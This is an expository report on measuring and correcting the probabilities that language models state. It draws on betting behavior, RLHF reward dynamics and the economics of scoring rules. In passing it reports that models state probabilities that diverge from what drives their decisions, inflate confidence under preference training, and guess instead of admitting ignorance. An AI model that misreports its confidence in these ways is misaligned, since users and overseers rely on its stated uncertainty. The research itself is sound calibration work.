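# Correcting the probabilities AI models state, using their separately measured betting and abstention behavior

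## What a stated probability is and what a correction could fix

A stated probability is the number that a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes when someone asks it how likely something is. People use these numbers to decide which answers to check and which events to prepare for. The numbers are often wrong in a consistent way, so they can be corrected. If a model is right only 75% of the time when it states 90%, a reader can treat its 90% as 75%.

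One way to find that out is to wait for results and count. Economists who study human judgment have developed another method that doesn't require waiting for results. They measure how a person handles risky choices, work out how this distorts the probabilities the person reports, and correct for the distortion. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues tried this on people in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* and found it feasible. The equivalent for a language model would start from the bets it accepts and the questions it declines to answer. Researchers have studied most parts of this method in language models but have done little to test them together.

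### Events and answers

Some stated probabilities concern an event in the world. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language models that searches the news and then forecasts. One typical question was whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster in a G20 country before 2025. The model gives a probability, which can later be compared with what happened.

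Other stated probabilities concern the model's own answer, and researchers often call these verbalized confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked each time for a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the letter was right. Researchers can also ask for a probability before the model attempts the problem. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, state a probability for each, and then try them.

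A model that has no idea of the answer should state a different probability in each of these settings. It should state 50% for a balanced yes/no event, 25% for a question with four options, and presumably something much lower for an unsolved research problem.

### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of 100 events to which a model gives a probability of 0.7, of which about 70 should happen.

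Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than the actual frequencies of the outcomes. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave its most confident answers a probability of about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Hedging means stating probabilities too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues describe a model giving 0.6 to events whose true probability is about 0.85, and they suspect the cause is RLHF, the training stage that rewards outputs for matching human preferences.

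The usual score for all this is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the thing turned out true and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

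A model that states 90% for every answer and is right 75% of the time has a squared error of 0.01 on each right answer and 0.81 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.21. If it had stated 75% throughout, the average would have been 0.1875. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the 15-point gap between stated probability and accuracy, and it is the most a correction could remove here. The remaining 0.1875 comes from the model giving its right and wrong answers the same probability.

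*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies a standard decomposition of the Brier score to forecasts of prediction-market questions. The decomposition splits the score into reliability (how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies), resolution (how well they separate likely events from unlikely ones) and the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves. A correction that replaces each stated probability with another but keeps their order can improve reliability but can't add resolution. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that, in the extreme case, a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated probabilities don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

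The conjecture study shows how much a correction might recover. On the 87 valid problems that were open when the model gave its numbers, it stated 0.617 on average and solved 9, about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than writing 50% everywhere. A flat 10% on every problem would have scored about 0.09. And yet the numbers carried information, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher number than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The order was decent and the level was terrible, which is the kind of error a correction suits. (The model picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. That selects for problems it had overrated, so the gap on an ordinary list might be smaller.)

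Most corrections work on log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*). On this scale 50% is 0, 75% is 1.10, 90% is 2.20 and 99% is 4.60, while 25%, 10% and 1% have the same values with a minus sign. The scale spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%, where a small change in percentage is a large change in odds. In the running example, halving the log-odds turns 90% (odds of 9 to 1) into 75% (odds of 3 to 1). Halving also takes 99% to about 91% and leaves 50% unchanged. Multiplying the log-odds by a number above 1 undoes hedging. The conjectures need a different correction, because their average stated probability is 62% and their success rate is 10%. Shrinking toward 50% can't move the average below 50%, so the correction has to subtract about 2.6 from the log-odds.

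It is hard to guess in advance which of these a given model needs. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found both overconfidence and underconfidence in recent models. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and word recall, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories. Models don't always hedge even about future events, although Alur and colleagues treat such hedging as a general habit of language models. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) adjusted GPT-5.1's forecasts with the type of correction that had helped the AIA Forecaster, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

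### A wrong belief or a wrong report

So far this report has judged stated probabilities against the facts. But a stated probability can be wrong in two ways, and a correction based on behavior can fix only one of them.

A model's underlying belief here means the degree of belief that best explains its choices and reports together. An observer infers it from behavior, and it implies nothing about inner experience. The reporting function is the rule that turns this belief into a written number. A stated probability can be wrong because the reporting function faithfully passes on a wrong belief or because it distorts a sound one. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They write that a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith, while a language model may write probabilities that don't reflect whatever governs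 its decisions.

We can offer the model that states 90% and is right 75% of the time tickets that pay one dollar if its answer is right. A ticket's break-even probability, at which buying it gains nothing on average, equals its price in dollars. An 80-cent ticket is therefore worth buying for someone who believes 90%, but not for someone who believes 75%. We assume for now that the model maximizes its expected payoff. If it buys only at 75 cents or less, it bets as if its probability were 75%, and the stated 90% is a distorted report. If it buys at any price up to 90 cents, the report is faithful and the belief is mistaken.

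The table illustrates this with invented numbers and adds a mixed case and another where the errors cancel. The behavioral correction replaces the stated number with the belief that the bets imply.

| Case | States | Buys a one-dollar ticket up to | Right | After behavioral correction | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted report | 90% | 75 cents | 75% | 75% | 0.210, 0.188 |
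| Mistaken belief | 90% | 90 cents | 75% | 90% | 0.210, 0.210 |
| Some of both | 90% | 82 cents | 75% | 82% | 0.210, 0.192 |
| Errors that cancel | 75% | 90 cents | 75% | 90% | 0.188, 0.210 |

Someone who sees only the stated numbers and the results can't tell the top three rows apart. In each, the model states 90% and is right 75% of the time. Outcomes reveal the sum of the two errors:

stated − frequency = (stated − belief) + (belief − frequency)

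Bets reveal only the first bracket, because a model bets on what it believes, whether or not it is true. A model that is sincerely and consistently wrong will bet on its mistakes, so its bets can't expose them. In the bottom row, the model's reports happen to offset its bad beliefs, so a correction that faithfully recovers the belief replaces a calibrated probability with a worse one.

It therefore matters how the total error divides, and the evidence is mixed. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with measures taken from the models' output probabilities and from the variation among their answers, across 30 models. For single classification items the link was weak on average, though better for stronger base models, so the reports could be heavily distorted. Studies of choices suggest less distortion. Smolin and Wilder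 (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred one underlying belief per case from reports, decisions and bets together, and found that stated probabilities measured it fairly well, especially in highly capable models. Yamin and colleagues found discrepancies between reports and decisions in medical diagnosis tasks, but these were small in the strongest models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models chose roughly as a rational agent would if the models' stated chances of success were true.

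If that holds generally, then much of the best models' overconfidence is in their beliefs, and a correction based on bets can't fix it. In the conjecture study, Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. This too sounds more like a mistaken belief than a distorted report, though nobody tested that by offering the model a bet.

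Some researchers want faithful reports for their own sake. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) use "faithful calibration" to mean agreement between the uncertainty a model expresses and the uncertainty it has, and they note that this can differ from ordinary calibration. A behavioral correction aims at faithful calibration, and it produces ordinary calibration only to the extent that the model's underlying beliefs are sound.

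### Doing without outcomes

Where outcomes are plentiful, a correction should use them, because they catch both errors. But for some questions, outcomes come too late or never. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. It also mentions questions about what a policy would have changed, which can never be resolved because we observe only one course of history. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) makes the same point about long-range scenarios in general.

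The outcomes of rare-event forecasts are known on time, but it takes many of them to reveal an error in the probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, when the true probability of each is 2%. About 40% of the time, at most one disaster will happen, and the model's record will look fine.

Some questions have no answer key. To get their 87 outcomes, Khaitan and colleagues let the model work on the problems for nearly three weeks, then backed the claimed solutions with machine-checkable proofs. Together with a few proofs of related problems, these ran to roughly 13,000 lines. Few users will do that much work to learn how often a stated 90% comes true.

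There are three ways to correct the probabilities a model states. The first is to fit a correction to known outcomes, as Platt scaling does by multiplying the log-odds by one number and adding another. The second is to infer the reporting function from the model's behavior and invert it. The third is to retrain the model to state better probabilities.

Correcting a model's stated probabilities from its behavior requires a profile, which is a summary of how the model bets or abstains. The profile has to come from different questions than the ones being corrected, partly because measuring behavior takes many prompts. Smolin and Wilder gave a model 16 different prompts for every case, and anyone who has done that for a question can estimate the model's belief directly, without a correction. A profile is useful only if someone measures it once and then applies it to single stated probabilities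 on other questions.

Asking a model for a probability may also change how it bets. In experiments with people, asking for a belief can change the choice that follows, and a model that has just written "90%" may well pick its bets to match. Yamin and colleagues avoid this by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. A model's numbers also vary by chance from one run to the next, so a correction fitted to the same numbers it is meant to repair will partly fit that variation and look better than it is. Fitting the correction on separate questions avoids this. It also lets the researcher choose questions where the right belief is known, such as draws from an urn of known contents, so that an odd bet must come from something other than a mistaken belief.

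This correction relies on the assumption that the model turns its beliefs into stated probabilities by the same rule for questions about the urn as for questions about the pandemic.

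## How training distorts the probabilities models state

A model's reporting function, which maps its beliefs to the probabilities it states, is a by-product of training, most of which has other aims. A correction can undo this mapping only if different beliefs still lead to different stated probabilities.

### Training on human preferences

Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers to instructions, which makes it usable as an assistant. RLHF starts from there. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score *R*. Fitting it means minimizing

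$$-\log \sigma(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

so a lead of one point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response.

Next, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm has been PPO (proximal policy optimization). On its own, it would push the model toward strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO (direct preference optimization), a popular shortcut, makes the same trade-off but learns directly from the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

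During training on human ratings, no one compares the probabilities a model states with outcomes. If a response contains "I'm 90% sure", raters like or dislike the 90% as they would any other text in the response.

### What a reward does to a stated number

Write π₀(*y*) for the probability that the starting model produces output *y*, π(*y*) for the probability after training, *r*(*y*) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

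$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't bring any gain. This requires *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) to have the same value for every output, and solving for π gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

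where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. So training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and rescales. DPO uses this relation in reverse. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, write it as *r* = β log(π/π₀), which reads the reward off from how far the model has moved.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write 60% or 90% after an answer, the reward is 0.2 higher for 90%, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of 90% by exp(0.2/0.1), about 7.4. The model now writes 90% about 88% of the time, and its average stated probability rises from 0.75 to about 0.86. The result depends heavily on the penalty: with β at 0.4 the model would write 90% only 62% of the time, and with β at 0.05 it would do so 98% of the time. (The formula gives the best point training could reach. Real training may stop well short of it.)

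The factor of 7.4 does not depend on what the model believes, because the reward in this example depends only on the number written. Reweighting changes how often the model writes each number, and the same number can then come from quite different beliefs. This makes the distortion harder to correct than a fixed replacement rule. If training replaced every 60% with 75% and every 90% with 95%, anyone who knew the rule could reverse it.

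In this example, the starting model usually states the probability it believes. Half of the questions are hard, and the model's belief that its answer is correct is 60%. The other half are easy, and its belief is 90%. On both kinds of question, it states its actual belief 80% of the time and the other number 20% of the time. The table shows how the same reward and penalty affect this model.

| Belief | Writes 90%, before and after training | Average stated probability, before and after |
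|---|---|---|
| 60% (hard questions) | 20%, 65% | 66%, 79% |
| 90% (easy questions) | 80%, 97% | 84%, 89% |

The average belief behind a stated 90% is 84% before training and 78% after. Replacing 90% with 78% improves calibration, but a reader still can't tell which of the 90s came from hard questions. If the model always writes its most likely number, a common setting in tests, the trained version states 90% for every question, so its stated probabilities no longer distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

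Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers would recover the difference, since the averages are 79% and 89%, but the correction has to work on a single stated probability.

### Do reward models favor confidence?

All this assumes that higher stated numbers get higher rewards. Leng and colleagues tested this by taking prompts that each came with a better and a worse response and adding a line with a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of a response differed only in that line, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was the better or the worse one. When the better response had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score, the reward models rated the worse one higher much more often than they had without the scores.

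This is very close to the bonus in the example. It is also a little surprising, because the data used to train reward models rarely include stated confidence scores. Perhaps the models learned to reward confident-sounding text in general, and this extends to high confidence scores.

The same researchers took two published models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, and compared each with its version from before preference training. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and had each rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a broad range of scores, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near the top.

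The paper says that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but its own training runs gave mixed results. It measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For Llama3-8B, one of the two models trained, this error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. Those runs included no prompts that asked for confidence, so the reward model had few stated numbers to score. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts included such a request and the reward model stayed the same, the error ended above its starting level in nine of the twelve.

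On everyday-knowledge questions answered without written reasoning, the model's average stated confidence was an estimated 93% before training, 94% after ordinary PPO and 99.7% after PPO with confidence requests. These estimates add the model's accuracy to its calibration error, which gives its average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level. Ordinary PPO lowered the calibration error because the model got more answers right while its confidence barely changed. After PPO with confidence requests, the stated probabilities were nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had a higher stated probability than a wrong one 51% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 59% before training. The reweighting formula predicts both the inflated confidence and the loss of information.

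Leng and colleagues then kept the same prompts but retrained the reward model to favor high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. When Llama3-8B answered directly, its calibration error fell on all six test sets, including from 0.222 to 0.121 on the everyday-knowledge questions. I put more weight on this result than on any before-and-after comparison, because only the reward differed.

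Training also distorts how models express doubt in words. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted phrases of certainty ("I'm certain it's") and phrases of doubt ("maybe it's") in the answers of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models at different stages of training. The base models and the GPT-3 version fine-tuned on instructions used more phrases of doubt than of certainty. After RLHF, phrases of certainty were more common. The researchers also had an open-source reward model score differently phrased answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with phrases of certainty 0.82 and answers with phrases of doubt −1.86.

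So this reward model penalized hedging but didn't favor emphatic certainty. The rater choices it was trained on show the same tendency much more weakly. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. The reward model scored plain statements almost six points higher than doubtful ones. If it was fitted in the usual way, that gap corresponds to a predicted chance of more than 99% that a rater would prefer the plain statement.

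Penalizing a model for expressing doubt is enough to make it sound sure, even if it adds no phrases of certainty. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with a phrase of certainty. The study is about wording, though, and a model that stops saying "maybe" won't necessarily state higher percentages.

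### Confidence in the model's own answers

Newer models change in the same direction. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They asked the models for a percentage for each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. The average calibration error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in their normal chat format. Post-training covers both fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The base models' error was already very high, so much of the problem with written percentages existed before post-training.

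In one experiment, researchers asked models how likely an answer was to be correct, changing only whether the answer appeared in the model's own message or the user's. The stated probability was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's own message. The gap ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama model to 35 points for the larger Qwen model.

The question's difficulty can't explain that gap, because the question is the same in both versions. The model's report could be distorted, or its belief could itself depend on who is speaking. Bets on both versions would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, a profile measured on answers supplied by the user will correct too little when applied to the model's own answers.

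Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared the intermediate computations of post-trained models with those of their base models. When both models chose the same answer, their computations stayed largely alike from layer to layer, but the post-trained model ended with higher confidence. In these cases, post-training seems to add confidence late without otherwise changing the judgment, and a correction might be able to remove that kind of distortion. But the researchers measured the probabilities the models assign to answer letters, and written percentages may behave differently.

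### Rewards for right answers

For mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, developers often replace the reward model with a simple test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the influence of raters' preferences, but it doesn't reward honest doubt. Two responses with the same answer earn the same reward, even if one states 60% confidence and the other 90%. The factor exp(reward/β) is then equal for both, so training doesn't change their relative odds or correct any exaggeration already present.

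Training can reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and its guesses on them are right 20% of the time. Guessing earns an average reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" earns 0. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, a model that starts out equally likely to give either response ends up guessing 88% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Kalai and others for a similar point, that training favors giving an answer over recognizing ignorance.

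Penalizing wrong answers would change the incentive to guess, and a reward based on a proper scoring rule would also depend on the probability the model states.

### Hedging about future events

In the AIA Forecaster report, Alur and colleagues describe the opposite error in forecasts and suspect the same cause. RLHF could produce both errors, because the reweighting formula works for any reward, and raters might well prefer confident answers about facts and cautious ones about the future. That preference still has to be demonstrated, and the report doesn't test for it. It doesn't compare models before and after RLHF or measure how reward models score bold and cautious forecasts.

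The paper gives two examples of hedging, both from OpenAI's o3 model. In one, the model forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. Because the record had stood for 14 years, the model estimated a better than 99% chance that it would last any given week. It then mentioned some small risks and lowered its forecast from 98% to 97%. This looks like caution added at the end, but one percentage point is a small distortion. In the other example, the model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month. The index had risen in about 61% of past months, so 60% seems a good forecast, and it looks like hedging only to someone who already knows that the index rose.

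Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, found something similar on a larger scale. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes questions from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news and market prices. The models mostly gave lower probabilities than the market to events that later happened. Llama 4 Scout gave less confident probabilities even when market prices implied near certainty. The researchers attribute this caution to the news sources added to the prompt, but they didn't test whether training caused it.

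A model that seems too cautious about events that happened may just be less informed, not miscalibrated. For example, suppose two perfectly calibrated forecasters predict events that happen half the time. One has good information and says 90% or 10%, while the other has poor information and says 70% or 30%. Among the events that happened, the first forecaster's average is 82% and the second's is 58%, so the second looks far too cautious even though its probabilities need no correction.

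The benchmark's overall scores fit this reading. The five models that Yang and colleagues highlight had calibration errors between 0.041 and 0.067, all lower than the market's 0.069. Llama 4 Scout had the worst Brier score of the five, 0.219 compared with the market's 0.187, as one would expect from a forecaster that made less use of its information.

### Difficulty and noise

Question difficulty, rather than a trained habit, could also explain both errors. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school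 admission tests, where accuracy was 59%, and generally underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the probability that the guess would be within a certain number of years of the actual age. Official life tables give the true probability. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%.

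Michael and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise in stated confidence, which follows the chance of being right only loosely and so changes too little as questions get harder or easier. They mention RLHF only as a possible further cause.

The starting model in the table above has not been rewarded for stating high numbers, its beliefs are sound, and its only fault is writing the wrong number 20% of the time. Yet it looks overconfident on hard questions, where it states 66% on average and is right 60% of the time, and underconfident on easy ones, where it states 84% and is right 90% of the time. These errors cancel over an equal mix, but the model would look overconfident overall on a test with more hard questions than easy ones. The nine-point gap between 88% and 79% therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose.

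Because of noise, single and averaged numbers can also need opposite corrections. When this model writes 90% once, it is right 84% of the time, so the number needs lowering. But when its answers to an easy question asked many times average 84%, the average needs raising to 90%. With forecasts on both sides of 50%, the same noise pulls averages toward 50%. The AIA Forecaster combines ten separate runs for each question, which could cause some of its hedging.

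Human forecasters provide a check because they weren't trained with RLHF. Alur and colleagues also applied their correction to the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. These forecasts scored best when their log-odds were multiplied by 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. Most of the need to push probabilities away from 50% therefore appears in people too, perhaps because each person knows only part of the evidence and the median doesn't add the parts together. A tendency specific to models may explain part of the difference between 1.72 and 2.27, but the two systems also combine forecasts differently.

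Noise and an upward push both seem to contribute to the errors. Noise alone can't explain all of the overconfidence, because it doesn't account for why the same answer gets 18 more points in the model's own message, or why a different reward model changes calibration when the prompts stay the same. But an upward push alone would remove most of the underconfidence on easy questions, as it does in the table, and Michael and colleagues still found plenty. The two also reinforce each other. In the table, training narrows the gap between the average stated probabilities for hard and easy questions from 18 points to under 10, which makes the stated probability an even poorer guide to difficulty.

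Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, had much less of this problem. On the life-expectancy questions, their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Developers train reasoning models heavily with right-or-wrong rewards, so rewards that don't account for uncertainty evidently don't prevent good calibration. These models may be better calibrated because working through a problem helps them judge how hard it is.

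A cleaner comparison would use versions of one model saved before and after RLHF. Researchers would ask both versions the same questions, with known probabilities and several levels of difficulty, and repeat each question many times in fresh conversations. If noise is the whole explanation, changes in calibration should track changes in accuracy and in the spread of the repeated answers, though the spread would capture only noise that varies between runs and would miss a consistent misjudgment of a question. If RLHF rewards high numbers regardless of belief, the odds of writing 90% instead of 60% should rise by the same factor on every question, including easy ones, and researchers should be able to predict that factor from the reward model's scores.

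A test for hedging would need forecasting questions, and researchers would have to look at single runs before combining them. They could then repeat the training with a reward model that doesn't favor caution, as Leng and colleagues did for confidence, and see whether the forecasts move away from 50%.

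## How economists correct people's reports for their attitude to risk

Economists who run experiments often need to know what participants believe. They usually pay participants more the closer their reports come to what happens, and they set the payments so that honest reports earn the most on average. But the payments also make every report a small gamble, and people who dislike gambling adjust their reports to reduce the risk. Economists correct for this adjustment, and researchers could copy their correction for language models.

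### Paying for the truth

The most common payment is the quadratic scoring rule. A participant reports a probability *r* that an event will happen and receives, in dollars,

$$1-(1-r)^2 \ \text{ if it happens}, \qquad 1-r^2 \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

This is one minus the squared error that goes into the Brier score. Someone who believes the probability is *p* expects to earn

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2] \;=\; 1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2$$

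Only the last term depends on the report, and it lowers the average payment unless *r* = *p*. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payment, therefore does best by reporting truthfully.

The formula also shows that the incentive to report honestly is weak. With a belief of 80%, an honest report earns 84 cents on average and a report of 70% earns 83. The lower report raises the payment in the bad case from 36 cents to 51, so a person doesn't have to be very cautious to prefer it.

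### The report of a cautious person

Economists describe caution with a utility function *u*, which gives the value a person puts on each amount of money. For a risk-averse person it flattens out as the amount grows, so an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. This person chooses *r* to maximize *p* *u*(1−(1−*r*)²) + (1−*p*) *u*(1−*r*²). Setting the derivative to zero gives

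$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{u'(1-r^2)}{u'(1-(1-r)^2)}$$

where *u′* is the value of a little extra money. After a report above 50%, the person has less money if the event fails to happen, so extra money is worth more in that case and the last fraction is greater than 1. The belief is then more extreme than the report. For a risk-neutral person the fraction equals 1 and the report is honest.

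For example, if a person with square-root utility, *u*(*x*) = √*x*, reports 70%, the two payments are 0.91 and 0.51, and the fraction is √(0.91/0.51), or about 1.34. Multiplying the reported odds of 2.33 by 1.34 gives odds of 3.12, or a belief of about 76%.

| Report | Payment if it happens | Payment if not | Belief behind the report (square-root utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
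| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 63% |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 76% |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 87% |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 95% |

For reports from 60% to 90%, the log-odds of the belief are between 1.34 and 1.38 times those of the report, so multiplying the report's log-odds by a single number would do nearly as well as the exact formula.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, give a case where the line is exactly straight. The payment there depends on the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what happened, and the person's risk aversion α is the same at every level of wealth. The report's log-odds then equal the belief's log-odds divided by 1 + α*b*, where *b* is the size of the stakes. They also prove, for yes/no events and under mild conditions on the payment rule, that a risk-averse person's report always lies between the belief and 50%,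 and that it moves closer to 50% as risk aversion grows. (Smaller stakes reduce the distortion in their logarithmic example. They make no difference with square-root utility.)

So economists could, in principle, calculate the slope of a correction from a person's attitude to risk, without knowing whether any of the predicted events happened. A risk-seeking person needs the opposite correction, because the same trade-off pushes that person's reports toward 0% and 100%.

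### Drawing a curve and reading it backwards

Using the formula requires knowing the person's utility function. It also assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and many don't. They tend to treat a 1% chance as if it were larger. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, avoided both problems by measuring the reporting function directly.

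Their 21 participants first watched series of twenty coin tosses. Half of the coins were fair, and the other half repeated their previous result 70% of the time. After each series, the participants reported the probability that the coin was of the repeating kind, and the quadratic scoring rule set their pay. They then made nine choices on paper, each among 21 gambles. Each gamble had two possible payments, which were the ones the same scoring rule gives for a report of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. A ten-sided die determined which payment a participant got, so the chance of each was known. Picking a gamble therefore amounted to picking a report for an event with a known chance, although the sheet didn't show which report each gamble matched.

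At a known chance of 80%, a risk-neutral person picks the gamble that belongs to a report of 80%. Someone more cautious might pick the one that belongs to 70%. If that person later reports 70% for a coin, the researcher reads it as a belief of 80%. The researcher plots the nine choices as points, joins them with straight lines, and uses the resulting curve to convert reports back to beliefs. One participant's curve passed through 62.5% at a known chance of 60% and through 77.5% at 70%. This participant was slightly bold in that range, so the correction lowered a report of 70%, which lies halfway between the two points, to 65%.

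Economists can make this correction without knowing why the curve bends. The same correction accounts for risk aversion, odd treatment of small probabilities, or a mixture of the two.

The correction changed little in this experiment. Only two participants chose exactly as a risk-neutral person would, but the corrected and reported numbers differed by just 3.6 percentage points on average. Sonnemans and Offerman had to drop three participants whose curves went down in places, so that a higher known chance went with a lower report. The largest error in the data came from a mistaken belief, which the correction left almost unchanged. Participants believed in streaks that weren't there, and gave the repeating coin an average probability of 60.8% when the tosses justified only 45.9%. After the correction, the average was 60.3%.

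Offerman and colleagues based their 2009 truth serum on this procedure and added a theory that covers departures from expected utility. Each of the 93 participants judged 100 statements about stock prices and then 20 about dice. For each stock statement, they saw a graph of a real Amsterdam share price from January to June of an unnamed year and reported the probability that the price on December 31 fell in a marked range. A typical dice statement was that two ten-sided dice would give a number from 1 to 25. The researchers knew the chance of every dice statement, so the 20 reports showed how each person's reports varied with known chances from 5% to 100%. The researchers could then correct a report of 65% on a stock, without knowing how the stock did, by replacing it with the dice chance at which the same person would report 65%.

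Strictly speaking, the corrected number is the known chance that the person treats as equivalent to the unknown one. If someone is warier of unknown odds than of known odds, such as those of dice, the number will still reflect that wariness. Offerman and colleagues consider this a benefit because it lets researchers use a scoring rule to study attitudes to unknown odds.

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues took care to encourage honest reports. Their instructions, reprinted in *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions of "A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians"*, had participants imagine reporting a chance of snow in Amsterdam for 100 different Marches, 35 of them snowy. Reporting 30% every time would score 770,000 points, while reporting the correct 35% would score 772,500, the highest possible total and a gain of about a third of one percent. In one version, a single statement drawn at random determined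 the pay. In another, the scores of all 120 statements counted, with the same maximum of 20 euros. Adding up many scores evens out luck, so a cautious person has less reason to distort their reports. Sonnemans and Offerman had also paid participants for every report, which may be why they found so little distortion, though they point out that people often don't behave as this argument predicts.

A researcher can also skip the curve and assume a form for the utility function. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) estimate risk attitudes and beliefs jointly, by finding the values that make all of a person's observed choices most likely. This is less safe than using the curve, because an error in the assumed utility function carries over into the estimated beliefs.

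### The flat stretch at 50%

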